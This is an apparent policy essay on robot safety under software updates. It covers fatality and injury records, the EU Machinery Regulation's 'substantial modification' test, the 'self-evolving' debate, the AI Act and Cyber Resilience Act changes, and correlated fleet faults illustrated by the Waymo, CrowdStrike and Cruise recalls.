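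Early robot deaths in the United States led to this kind of learning. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, recounts the first one that the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) investigated under its fatality programme, in 1984. The robot's arm struck a worker who had entered a die-casting cell without shutting off the power. That December, NIOSH published advice on preventing such injuries. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, also drew recommendations for prevention from a single death.

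EU law also uses accident records. When the European Commission changes the list of products that face stricter conformity assessment, Article 6(5) of the EU Machinery Regulation requires it to consider past harm, defects that authorities have found, known accidents and serious "close calls", and accident data for at least the preceding four years. Member states had to supply this information by 20 July 2025 and must do so again every five years.

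These periods suit presses and saws, which stay much the same for decades. A robot that gets an update every month goes through 48 versions in four years. The accident data would mix all of them, and by the time anyone analysed an injury, the version that caused it could be out of use.

But the EU can sometimes require stricter assessment before accidents happen. The Commission can put a category of machine that presents a serious inherent risk in Part A, where assessment by a notified body is compulsory, if no suitable standards exist or if existing risk assessment methods are uncertain for a new technology. The EU put safety components with self-evolving behaviour in Part A when it adopted the Regulation, without waiting for four years of injuries.

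### What the accident records contain

Layne's study is one of the few attempts to count robot deaths across a whole country. The US Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics runs, has no separate code for robots. Layne therefore searched its short written accounts for words such as "robot", "cobot", "driverless" and "exoskeleton", then read each match to confirm that a robot was involved. This produced 41 deaths from 1992 to 2017:

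| Circumstance | Deaths | Share of the 41 |
|---|---|---|
| The robot was stationary, not mobile | 34 | 83% |
| The robot hit the worker while moving under its own power | 32 | 78% |
| The death occurred in manufacturing | 32 | 78% |
| Someone was doing maintenance on the robot | 24 | 59% |
| The account mentions a cell, cage or curtain | 10 | 24% |

The accounts describe the task in 17 of the 24 maintenance deaths, and in 12 of those the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. A common pattern was therefore a worker entering a fixed robot's area to deal with a small problem. For fixed robots, Layne recommends enforcing the guarded area and shutting off and locking out all power during such work. Employers control all of these measures, so the study supports the rules' emphasis on the site.

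Layne also summarises three investigations. In one, a robotic platform struck a worker after a light sensor was tripped by accident. In another, a moulding machine started its next cycle while a worker was on top of the robot looking for tools. In the third, a laser-guided forklift started moving again while a worker was trying to remove debris from it. Going by these descriptions, the machines may have been working as designed.

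The count is probably too low. Layne thinks the limited list of keywords and the lack of detail in some accounts led to missed cases. According to Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*, NIOSH researchers had earlier reported 61 deaths for 1992 to 2015, 20 more than this count despite covering a shorter period. The difference suggests that the total depends heavily on how researchers search and what they count as a robot.

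There were 19 deaths in the first 13 years and 22 in the next 13, while annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. This suggests that the risk of death per robot fell, although worldwide figures are only a rough guide to how many robots American factories installed. The search may also have missed more of the early deaths, because the early accounts were less detailed. If so, the risk fell further than these figures suggest.

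The records are much less useful for software. The accounts in the census leave out brand names and other proprietary information. If the same faulty program led to a death in Ohio and another in Michigan, a researcher could not tell from the accounts that the two robots had the same maker, let alone that they ran the same version of the program. Layne noted the type of robot, whether it was mobile and whether anyone was maintaining it, but did not record what software it ran.

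Data on injuries have similar problems. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, an analysis of severe injury reports to the US workplace safety regulator, also calls for more structured and detailed accounts. South Korea has data on more cases, but each was added only after somebody got hurt. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* examines 369 accidents that injured operators there between 2009 and 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing, and traces their direct causes back to root causes.

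### Faults that nobody notices

Even a fatal accident can go unnoticed. Layne describes the first robot-related death in the United States, at a car plant in 1979. An arm that retrieved parts struck a worker and kept working, and nobody found the victim for 30 minutes.

DGUV warned in its 2015 guide that people cannot judge the hazards of robot production just by watching it. Several linked robots may carry out complicated movements and change speed without warning, and a robot that looks switched off may be waiting for a signal. An operator who knows the rhythm of a fixed program can at least tell when a movement is unusual. An arm running a learned policy may approach every box slightly differently, and an update may change how it does everything, so an unusual movement isn't necessarily a sign of a fault.

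Some faults are too rare for one site to notice. Suppose a fault makes the arm swing the wrong way once in 100,000 hours of operation. A robot that runs 10 hours a day would do this about once in 27 years. If a software version is in use for a month, the chance that the fault occurs at a site with one robot is about 0.3 percent, but it would occur about once a day somewhere in a fleet of 10,000 such robots. If the operator does see it, it will look like an isolated glitch. The technician finds nothing broken, restarts the arm and can't make it happen again.

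Gradual changes are hard to see for a different reason. Suppose a mobile warehouse robot shares its aisles with people, and the maker retrains its policy every month to save time. If each version passes people 2 centimetres closer than the last, the robot will pass 24 centimetres closer after a year, but workers would not notice the change from any single update. A brake also wears gradually, but an employer can detect the wear by regularly measuring the arm's stopping distance. There is no equally simple measurement of how considerately a robot moves around people, and an employer who compares each version only with the one before may never see the total change.

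Conditions can also change while the software stays the same. A perception network may recognise people less reliably once the camera lens is dusty or staff start wearing dark winter jackets. It still detects most of them, so the system seems to work.

Near misses are the largest gap in the records. The Machinery Regulation lists serious near misses among the evidence, but somebody has to notice and report them first. If a robot arm passes just behind the head of a worker who is looking at a clipboard, it may go unnoticed.

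Good safety functions can make this worse. Each time the protective stop halts an arm that should not have moved, nobody gets hurt, and the operator presses reset. If an update doubles the number of such stops, staff may treat them as a nuisance instead of a warning. Some may then try to bypass the safeguard, and DGUV's accident figures include cases in which people did this. The robot could record every stop and close pass, including those behind a worker's back, so its logs could be much better evidence than people's memories. The logs only help if someone collects them and looks for patterns.

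### A robot at home

Both assumptions are much weaker in a private home. A wheeled robot might clear the table, load the dishwasher and carry laundry. The buyer unpacks it and switches it on. No integrator measures the kitchen, and no safety officer decides who may come near the robot or checks it again after an update.

Industrial and service robots have different users, and the standards reflect this. ISO 10218, which excludes home robots, assumes that operators are working adults. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2026), a working draft of a standard for both kinds of robot, notes that people of any age or ability may use service robots.

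The main standard for home robots has been ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots. It addresses their hazards on the condition that the robot is "properly installed and maintained" (ISO, 2014) and used as intended or in reasonably foreseeable ways. In a factory, the integrator and the employer have to ensure this, but in a home it depends on the resident.

ISO is now replacing this edition, and its catalogue lists the new one as a final draft in the approval phase. The draft that went out for comment, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), extends the standard to service robots in general, including professional ones, and adds clauses on cybersecurity and on robots that use lifts. It no longer covers robots that carry people, excludes toys and medical robots, and leaves cleaning robots and lawn mowers to other standards. Its requirements apply to the manufacturer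 and the supplier, although, according to the introduction, the risks vary with how people install, program, operate and maintain the robot.

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, criticises the revision in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). Lee argues that safety at home depends on the person as well as the robot, because the person reacts to the robot and that reaction changes what the robot perceives and does next. For example, someone startled by the arm might step back, and the robot might treat this as a clear path and move closer.

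A factory designer can usually specify the task, the space and the people involved in advance. Lee points out that children, visitors, pets and clutter are normal in a home. A robot restricted to tidy rooms and healthy adults would not be much use there.

According to Lee, the revision acknowledges hazards such as unpredictable behaviour and wrong autonomous decisions, but has no binding criteria, test methods or enforcement for hazards that arise between a person and a robot. Lee also asks whose way of walking should count as normal when a committee sets a threshold. Older people are often the intended users of care robots, yet the working groups do not systematically include them.

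Lee overstates part of this. The 2024 draft has a section on autonomous decisions and another on whether people are aware of the robot, each with its own subclause on verification and validation. Enforcement is also normally left to the law, not to a standard. But Lee is right about the harder problem. A robot may pass every test in a laboratory kitchen and still misjudge a resident who walks with a frame and sometimes stops halfway across the room. The drafters acknowledge a version of this in a footnote, under which anyone using the standard figures for how fast people approach a machine must first consider whether they apply to elderly people and children. The 1.6 metres per second in the light-curtain example is one of those figures.

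The best reply to Lee is that manufacturers already sell machines for places they have never seen. Nobody inspects a kitchen before a robot vacuum cleaner is used there. The maker designs for the worst home it can reasonably imagine, and keeps the machine so light, slow and weak that the details of the home hardly matter. The same approach could work for a small robot that picks up toys, but it gets harder as robots become more useful, because an arm that can lift a full pan of soup can also spill it over a child. Cutting the power doesn't always make a robot safe either, since one that balances on two legs may fall.

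It is also less clear which law applies. The Machinery Regulation protects consumers as well as workers, but it excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. The revised ISO 13482 has an annex relating it to the Machinery Regulation, so its drafters evidently expect the Regulation to cover at least some service robots. It is debatable whether a general-purpose home robot with a wireless connection counts as a household appliance.

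Research does not yet fill these gaps. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focus on physical safety, with less work on cybersecurity and standards.

The assumption that people will see a failure is also unreliable in a home. A resident may not know what the robot is supposed to do, and a person with dementia may not remember what it did yesterday. Workplace inspectors have no role in an ordinary household. The Regulation's list of sources includes the European Injury Database, which draws on hospital data, so an injury at home can count as evidence. If a robot bumps into someone without injuring them, the incident will probably not appear there, and the maker may hear of it only if the family complains.

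Households do receive safety information. A consumer guide from BSI lists wrong decisions by the robot among the possible hazards, and calls for clear labels, safety warnings and a detailed user manual. In a factory, such information is the last safeguard, after safer design and protective devices. At home, it has to replace much of what an integrator, a trainer and an inspector would provide, and a printed manual describes the robot as it was before its first software update.

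## When does a software update require a new conformity assessment?

Like its printed manual, a robot's declaration of conformity describes the robot as it was on the day of sale. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, a later update requires a new conformity assessment only if it is a "substantial modification". The definition is narrow, so most updates that a maker sends to its own robots will probably fall outside it, and these can include updates that make a robot more dangerous.

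### What the CE mark covers

Article 24 requires a manufacturer to put the CE mark on the machine "visibly, legibly and indelibly" before the machine goes on sale or into use. If the machine is unsuitable for marking, the mark goes on the packaging and the accompanying documents. The mark does not refer to a software version, so it stays the same however many updates the robot receives.

The manufacturer's main duty, under Article 10, is to make sure that the machine meets the safety requirements at the same point, when it places the machine on the market or puts it into service. A robot that lacks only its application software already counts as complete machinery, and the conformity assessment has to include that software, so a company can't certify a robot arm without it and add it later.

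EU law treats each robot as a separate product, so a new unit must be safe with the software it has when it leaves the factory. A maker that still sells the model must therefore keep its risk assessment up to date, and Article 10 requires it to take account of design changes during series production. Much of that work is also relevant to older robots that receive the same software. But an older robot may have worn brakes or stand in a cell that an integrator measured for an earlier software version. Once the maker stops selling the model, there are no new units to assess.

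### The test for a substantial modification

Under Article 3(16), a modification is substantial only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It happens after the machine has gone on sale or into use, "by physical or digital means".
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- The risk makes further protection necessary. This must be either guards or protective devices that require a change to the existing safety control system, or measures to ensure stability or mechanical strength.

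The word "digital" means that software alone can be enough. The other conditions then exclude most software updates.

According to recital 32 of the Regulation, one of the numbered explanations at the start of the EU law, the risk assessment should address future software updates that are foreseen when the machine goes on the market. This suggests that an update counts as planned only if the maker foresaw it and assessed its risks before selling the robot. If deciding to send an update were enough to make it planned, a maker's update to its own product could never be substantial.

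Recitals guide interpretation but don't create duties. However, the binding text gives this reading some support. It treats a machine's lifetime as including digital modifications that the manufacturer foresees, and protective measures must aim to eliminate risk throughout the foreseeable lifetime.

The definition is less clear about how detailed the plan must be. One maker might write that it will retrain the grasping policy every month. Another might write that no version will move the arm faster than 2 metres per second or lift more than 20 kilograms, and that it will test each version against those limits. An integrator can design a cell around the second plan but learns almost nothing from the first. Giving both plans the same exemption would be odd, but the definition doesn't rule it out.

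It also matters who the manufacturer is. A robot maker that sells a complete warehouse robot is its manufacturer, but the manufacturer of a palletising cell is the integrator. Read literally, the test for the cell then depends on what the integrator foresaw, which in turn depends on what the arm's maker disclosed. The arm's maker could plan an update for years without the integrator foreseeing it.

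If such an update were substantial, Article 18 would treat whoever "carries out" the modification as the manufacturer of the cell. The Regulation does not settle whether that is the arm's maker, which sent the file, or the employer, which agreed to install it.

The condition about further protection is unusual because it depends on the remedy rather than on how dangerous the change is. This is sensible because if the existing safeguards still work, the original assessment still protects people, and repeating it would take time and money in a sector where about 98 percent of companies are small or medium-sized. The condition also suits physical changes, since it distinguishes adding a second conveyor that needs an interlocked gate from replacing a worn belt.

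This condition suits software less well, because makers usually fix dangerous software by changing the software again. If an update makes an arm pass too close to people, the maker will probably send another update that widens the margin, rather than add a fence or a light curtain. The dangerous update may therefore never meet the condition. It is debatable whether the wider margin is itself a digital protective device, given that the Regulation recognises digital safety components.

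### Four updates put through the test

The table shows the likely result for four changes to a robot that is already at work.

| Change | Did the manufacturer foresee it? | Does it increase risk? | Does it need the listed kinds of protection? | Substantial? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security patch | Usually | Usually not | No | No |
| Higher speed limit | Depends on the plan | Yes | Depends on the site | Possibly |
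| Retrained grasping policy | Usually, in general terms | Hard to know in advance | Rarely | Rarely |
| Customer's own change, such as handing parts to workers | No | Yes | Probably | Probably |

A security patch might close a hole in the program that downloads updates. Recital 26 excludes repair and maintenance that do not affect compliance with the safety requirements, and most patches resemble maintenance. But if the patch adds a security check that delays the stop signal by 50 milliseconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second gets 8 centimetres further before the arm stops. A light curtain at exactly the minimum distance is now 8 centimetres too close. Someone has to move it, but moving a curtain does not add a protective device. The patch is therefore still not a substantial modification, even though the cell no longer has the safety distance that the integrator calculated.

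An update that raises the speed limit could be substantial at one site and not at another. In the earlier example, a faster arm needed its light curtain 32 centimetres further away. A customer with enough floor space can move it. Where a wall is in the way, the integrator might have to add a laser scanner and connect it to the safety controller, which would meet the condition. A manufacturer with 250 robots in a country may not know which sites have the wall. If the manufacturer had foreseen the higher speed before the sale, the update would not be substantial even at those sites. The danger would be the same, but it would have to be addressed under other duties.

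Speed can also affect stability. A mobile robot that brakes harder with a heavy load may need a wider base to avoid tipping over. An update can meet the stability part of the test without requiring any change to the control system, so this part may apply to more updates to two-legged robots, which rely on software to stay upright.

If a retrained grasping policy drops so many more boxes that the protective stop needs PL e instead of PL d, the integrator might have to replace the light curtain with a better one. It is unclear whether a replacement counts as an "addition". The larger problem is that the maker can apply the legal test properly only if it already knows what the new policy does, and it may not learn about the dropped boxes until weeks after the release.

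A customer's own software change can require a new conformity assessment. Suppose a warehouse operator retrains the policy so that a robot arm hands parts to workers instead of putting them on a belt, but the integrator had assumed that nobody would stand within reach. If the change needs new scanners connected to the safety controller, the operator becomes the manufacturer and must assess the risks, compile the technical file and declare conformity on its sole responsibility. Under Article 25, it can assess an ordinary robot itself but needs a notified body for a product in Part A of the Regulation's list. It does not have to repeat tests on connected machines that the change does not affect.

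Article 17 is stricter with importers and distributors, who become manufacturers if they modify a product in a way that might affect compliance, even if the change doesn't require a new guard. Private individuals who modify their own robots for their own use do not become manufacturers.

A customer that changes one robot can therefore face a full conformity assessment, while a maker that changes 10,000 robots as planned does not. This is partly reasonable, because the maker has the design documents and should have assessed the planned updates before the sale. But the difference is justified only if that assessment was detailed enough to identify the risks of those updates.

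### What the maker still has to do

A manufacturer still has duties after an update that is not substantial. If it has reason to believe that a robot it sold does not conform, Article 10 requires it to correct, withdraw or recall the robot immediately. If there is a risk to people, it must also inform the authorities in the member states where it sold the robot. The article uses the present tense, which suggests that the duty also covers faults introduced by an update. Manufacturers must also test samples of the machines they have sold where the risks justify it. These duties mostly depend on the manufacturer noticing that something is wrong.

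The manufacturer must keep the declaration of conformity "continuously updated" under Article 21. It can publish the declaration online, so it could issue a new one with each software version. The article does not specify whether a new version calls for a new declaration.

The technical requirements in Annex III have more to do with software. Under Section 1.1.9, on protection against corruption, a remote device that communicates with the robot must not cause a hazardous situation. An update server is presumably such a device. The manufacturer must also identify the software and data that are critical for safety and protect them against accidental or deliberate corruption. For example, if a download breaks off halfway, the robot must not start moving with half of a new program.

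Section 1.2.1 requires software versions to be logged for five years, but only for safety software. A new grasping policy would normally not appear in that log, though section 1.1.9 requires the robot to collect evidence of any change to its installed software. National authorities can request the five-year log to check conformity, but the section does not give employers or injured workers access to it.

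Section 1.2.1 also limits what can change after the sale. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, including while the machine is learning. This restriction does not mention the manufacturer. A manufacturer that sends an update might still count as an operator, because Annex III's definition includes people who adjust or maintain the machine, but that reading seems strained for a company sending updates from a server in another country.

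Annex III adds requirements for machines with "self-evolving" behaviour that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include any hazards foreseeable at the time of sale from the intended evolution of that behaviour. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. If software ensures a safety function, the machine must also record data on its safety-related decisions and keep the data for one year. It must be possible to correct the machine at all times.

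Europe's standards bodies are writing EN 50742, a standard for sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1. They aimed to publish it in October 2026, according to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). Many of the position papers sent to the Commission called for delaying the cybersecurity provisions. In April the Commission did not foresee a delay, and a manufacturers' representative suggested having a "Plan B".

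### The dispute over "self-evolving behaviour"

Part A lists the products that a notified body must assess. Its two machine-learning categories cover a safety function only if the function's behaviour is at least partly "self-evolving". The dispute is over whether this includes networks that are trained before sale to recognise people and do not change afterwards.

On the narrow reading, only systems that keep learning while in use are self-evolving. This is the more natural meaning of the words, since a robot retrained every month by its maker's engineers is not changing itself. Annex III also refers to a "learning phase" and to an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour, which would be strange ways to describe a fixed file of weights. The law's history supports this reading too, because the Commission's 2021 proposal covered AI systems that ensure safety functions in general, and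 lawmakers chose narrower wording.

On the wide reading, behaviour is self-evolving if it was learned in training rather than written by a programmer, even if the network never changes afterwards. The best argument for this reading is that the narrow one would leave the two categories almost empty. Section 1.2.1 already forbids changes during learning that could lead to a hazardous situation, so few manufacturers will sell a safety function that keeps learning in use. One of the Regulation's grounds for putting products in Part A is also uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology, and that uncertainty exists for fixed networks too.

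The narrow reading is probably closer to the text, but the wide one fits the purpose better. The choice matters for updates because under a type-examination, in which a notified body examines a specimen of the design, the manufacturer normally has to report changes that could affect the design's conformity and get them approved. This duty applies whether or not a change counts as a substantial modification. The maker of a people-detecting network in Part A could therefore need outside approval for a new version, even one planned from the start.

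Such a review can build on an earlier certificate. The European Commission's minutes describe supplementary certificates for machines already certified under the old Directive. For these machines, the notified body examines only the new requirements on cybersecurity, AI or both.

The Commission's guide to the Regulation could settle some of this in practice. CECE reported in spring 2026 that the guide's drafters were also working on substantial modification. According to IBF Solutions, the first draft chapters came out on 19 October 2026, and the complete guide is still to follow. The expert group plans to approve the guide after a written consultation, possibly one chapter at a time.

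Even the finished guide will not be legally binding. When the expert group discussed a dispute about seat belts, member states warned that courts would ultimately follow the legal text, and the same would apply to the term "self-evolving". *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), from the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, lists a recommendation sheet that the notified bodies have written on the two categories. A manufacturer that wants to sell a learned safety function in January 2027 will probably do best to ask a notified body how it interprets the wording and keep the answer on file.

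### How machinery left the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has its own rules for "high-risk" AI systems, including some safety components of machines. Until July 2026, a robot's people-detecting network could have come under both that Act and the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed most of this overlap.

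It did so by moving the Machinery Regulation from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B. The high-risk rules apply directly to products under Section A, but only a few articles apply to those under Section B, including the one that defines which systems are high-risk. The Commission must now write equivalent requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after the sale and reporting serious incidents. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as relocated rather than dropped.

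Until the EU has suitable standards under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act. The Commission intends to request separate standards for AI-enabled machinery, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

Industry argues that covering one safety function with two laws duplicates work and could produce conflicting answers. Engineers have to assess a robot's people detector together with the brakes, the stopping distance and the layout of the cell, so it makes sense to put all the requirements in one law. EUROGIP explains that a manufacturer should no longer have to assess the AI component under the AI Act and the complete machine separately. Avoiding the second assessment matters most to small firms.

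In Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (2026), the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) objects to the change, giving the example of a forklift with an AI emergency brake. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the system fails to recognise the person, and the driver has to brake. Afterwards, no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. The ETUC argues that the change leaves such systems without AI-specific rules until 2028, and that standards cannot fill the gap because they cannot create protections that the law does not contain.

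The ETUC is right about standards, but the gap is smaller than it suggests. The same amendment postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in all products by a year, to 2 August 2028, so they would not have applied to the forklift before then even if machinery had stayed in Section A. The more serious risk is that the Commission will deliver the replacement requirements late or make them weaker. Parliament and the Council can also block the Commission's text, which would protect workers from a weak version but delay the replacement further.

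In the forklift example, the Machinery Regulation already requires a record of the braking system's safety-related decisions if the system counts as "self-evolving" and operates with some autonomy. The requirement does not apply if that term excludes fixed networks. Even where the record exists, Annex III gives a safety representative no right to it, since its only purpose is to show conformity to the authorities.

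How the word is interpreted may also determine which systems are subject to the new requirements in 2028. These will cover only AI that is high-risk under the AI Act, and a safety component counts as high-risk only if the product must be assessed by an outside body. For machine learning in robots, whether that assessment is required depends mostly on Part A. A narrow reading would therefore exempt many fixed networks from both the compulsory assessment by a notified body and the requirements that are supposed to replace the AI Act.

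The ETUC also worries about the definition of a safety component, which the amendment has already changed. A component now fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The provider decides the intended purpose, and a recital excludes systems meant only for user assistance, automation or convenience. An emergency brake should still qualify if described honestly, but a maker could be tempted to call a similar system "driver assistance". The definition also includes components whose failure endangers people, whatever their purpose. This could even cover a grasping policy that drops heavy boxes, although the recital supports excluding it.

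### Three definitions and a duty to patch

The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's 2024 law on the security of connected products, also use the term "substantial modification". Each defines it differently:

| Law | Does planning exempt a change? | What makes an unexempted change substantial? |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Yes, if the manufacturer foresaw or planned it | It increases risk and needs the listed kinds of protection |
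| AI Act | Yes, if the provider planned it in the initial conformity assessment | It affects compliance with the high-risk requirements, or changes the intended purpose |
| Cyber Resilience Act | The definition has no such exemption | It affects compliance with the cybersecurity requirements, or changes the intended purpose |

Suppose a maker retrains its people-detecting network without having planned to, and the new version misses more people in dark clothing. Under the AI Act, the change is substantial if the network no longer meets the accuracy requirement. Under the Machinery Regulation, it is substantial only if the robot also needs, for example, an extra scanner connected to the safety controller. The AI Act is also clearer about planning, because a change counts as planned only if the initial assessment included it.

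The AI Act's definition of a substantial modification suits software better, but the 2026 amendment did not bring it into machinery law. The Commission will add its new requirements to Annex III of the machinery law, and it cannot change the definition in Article 3 this way. The Commission has to reflect the AI Act's quality-management rules, which include procedures for managing modifications. It does not have to reflect Article 43 of the Act, which requires a new conformity assessment for substantially modified systems. Manufacturers may therefore have to document how they handle changes, but the narrow test for a new assessment stays the same.

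From December 2027, when its main requirements apply, the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of connected robots to fix vulnerabilities without delay during a support period that normally lasts at least five years. Manufacturers therefore won't be able to avoid the question of reassessment by never changing the software after certification. A robot used for ten years will need many patches, and without them it would be easier to attack.

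One part of the Act, the reporting duty, has applied since 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents within 24 hours. *CRA-Meldepflicht* (2026), an article on the German engineering site ingenieur.de, notes that the duty also covers machines that customers have had for a long time. The Commission received more than 250 comments on its draft guidance to the Act, and EUbusiness' *Brussels issues guidance to support businesses' implementation of EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reported its publication in July.

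The duty to patch does not require a maker to change how the robot moves. Where technically feasible, the Act requires manufacturers to provide security updates separately from updates that change functions. A maker could therefore keep the grasping policy and the safety program fixed for years while it patches the network software. Under the Act, a patch that only reduces security risk and does not change the intended purpose is normally not a substantial modification. But a maker can patch this way only if it designed the software in separate parts. If a patch arrives in the same file as a retrained policy, the employer has to accept the new behaviour to close the security hole.

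## What changes when one fault reaches every robot at once?

A mistake in a software update reaches every robot that installs it. If assembly workers occasionally crimp a cable badly, a large fleet will have a few faulty robots at any time. But when all the robots run the same software, a programming fault is present in either all of them or none. The average number of faulty robots can be the same in both cases, so a calculation for one machine at a time does not show the difference.

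### None or all

Suppose each of 10,000 robots independently has a 0.1 percent chance of a defect. On average, 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 of them are defective. The standard deviation, the typical distance from that average, is √(10,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), or about 3. Nearly every such fleet has between 1 and 20 defective robots, so the maker knows roughly how many spare parts and technicians it will need.

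Now suppose the defect can only come from one update that all the robots receive, and the update has a 0.1 percent chance of being defective. The average number of defective robots is still 10. But 999 times out of 1,000 no robot is defective, and one time in 1,000 all 10,000 are. The standard deviation is 10,000 × √(0.001 × 0.999), or about 316, which is a hundred times as large as when defects occur independently.

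Many real fleets are somewhere in between, because a software mistake may affect only robots with a certain gripper or on a certain kind of floor. The correlation ρ measures how closely defects in any two robots go together, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always the same). For n robots, correlation multiplies the variance (the square of the standard deviation) by 1 + (n − 1)ρ compared with independent robots. With 10,000 robots and a correlation of 0.01, the variance is about 101 times as large, and the standard deviation rises from 3 to about 32. The beta factor describes a similar effect for two channels in one safety stop, but here the effect extends over thousands of machines.

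A worker who stands next to one robot faces a 0.1 percent chance that it is defective, whether faults affect robots separately or all at once. The machinery rules roughly address this worker's risk, since they grade each safety function on each machine. The difference matters more to people who depend on many robots. A warehouse with 20 robots can usually cover for a broken one with the other 19, but not if an update has disabled all 20. A manufacturer with enough technicians for ten repairs can't send them to 10,000 sites.

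### Ten dangerous movements a day

A defective robot may not hurt anyone right away. Suppose an update has a fault that causes a dangerous movement once in 10,000 hours of operation. In the example fleet, where each robot runs 10 hours a day, a single robot would make such a movement about once every 1,000 days, but the whole fleet would make about ten a day.

Harm can accumulate before anyone reacts. If a fault causes about ten dangerous movements a day across a fleet of 10,000 robots, and the maker needs 30 days to notice, understand and correct it, the fleet will have made about 300 dangerous movements. But the fleet also produces evidence 10,000 times as fast as one robot, so a maker that collects data from every site could have ten examples after the first day.

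Whether shared faults do more harm on average than separate ones depends largely on how fast the maker reacts. Suppose each of the ten robots with independent defects makes a dangerous movement once in 1,000 days, and nobody ever traces the cause. Over ten years, they make about 36 such movements in total. A fleet with monthly updates receives 120 updates in that time. If each update has a 0.1 percent chance of containing the fault, the expected number of faulty updates is 0.12. Each faulty update causes ten dangerous movements a day until the maker stops it, so the expected total is 1.2 movements for each day the maker takes to react. The shared fault therefore does less harm on average if the maker reacts within about 30 days, and more if it takes longer.

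These figures are invented, and the threshold depends on them. For a maker whose updates are ten times as likely to be faulty, it is only three days. The harm is also uneven, which the average does not show. There is an 89 percent chance that no faulty update arrives in ten years, but if one does, it can cause hundreds of dangerous movements within weeks, at sites in many countries.

### Faults that appeared with an update

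Fleets of driverless taxis, or robotaxis, provide good public evidence of how fast companies react to faults. In the United States, companies report safety defects in these vehicles to the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The law calls this a recall even if the company fixes the fault with a software update.

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, reported the clearest example of a fault introduced by an update. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 vehicles that could stop for a school bus and then drive on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The software already had features to keep a car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior, and it then sometimes calculated that the waiting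 car was in the school bus's way and moved the car.

An impact analysis of the August release could easily have missed this. The developers had changed the predictions, but the feature that then moved the car was an old one that had not caused this problem before.

Most of the fleet had the new software by mid-September. Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known event on 22 September, but engineers identified the fault only in October, when they analysed why cars were passing school buses more often. An internal safety committee decided on 30 October to send an urgent fix, which reached the last car on 17 November. Nobody was hit. The cars received 12 traffic citations, about one for every 256 cars, so someone who looked after a single car would probably have noticed nothing.

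The fix came 56 days after the first known event. In the example fleet, a delay that long would mean 560 dangerous movements, and it is well past the 30-day threshold.

CrowdStrike, which sells security software for business computers, released a faulty update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows devices crashed. Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it, but technicians had to repair many of the crashed ones by hand. The number of Windows machines connected to CrowdStrike did not return to about 99 percent of its earlier level until 29 July. A robot that no longer starts has the same problem because it can't download the correction.

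The flaw was almost five months older than the update. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces it to a version of the program from February 2024, in which one part was built to read 21 pieces of data and another supplied only 20. The test files and the first files sent to customers accepted any value for the 21st piece, so they worked without the program looking it up. One of the July files required a specific value, so the program had to read data that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

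CrowdStrike had put the program through Microsoft's certification tests with the latest data files at the time. The July file came later, so customers' computers were no longer running the certified combination of program and data. CrowdStrike stresses that such files are "configuration data" and not code. A robot's weights are in a similar position if the maker has an outside body test the program that runs the network and then replaces the weights every month.

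In both cases, an update exposed a weakness in something older. Testing only what has changed would not reliably catch such faults, because the old and new parts may each work well separately. CrowdStrike's remedies included testing every new file inside the program that reads it and releasing updates in stages.

### Faults that were probably there all along

Other recalls concern faults that no particular update seems to have introduced. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing them into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, then part of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but still hit the pedestrian. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software wrongly classified this as a collision from the side. The car therefore tried to pull over out of traffic, dragging the person forward, although the safe state in this situation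 was to stand still.

Cruise's recall covered 950 copies of its driverless software, going back to October 2021. The fault had probably existed for much of that time without being triggered. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A single car driving 100 miles a day would take 270 to 2,700 years to cover that distance, but a fleet of 10,000 would take 10 to 100 days. Test drives with a few cars would have been unlikely to find the fault.

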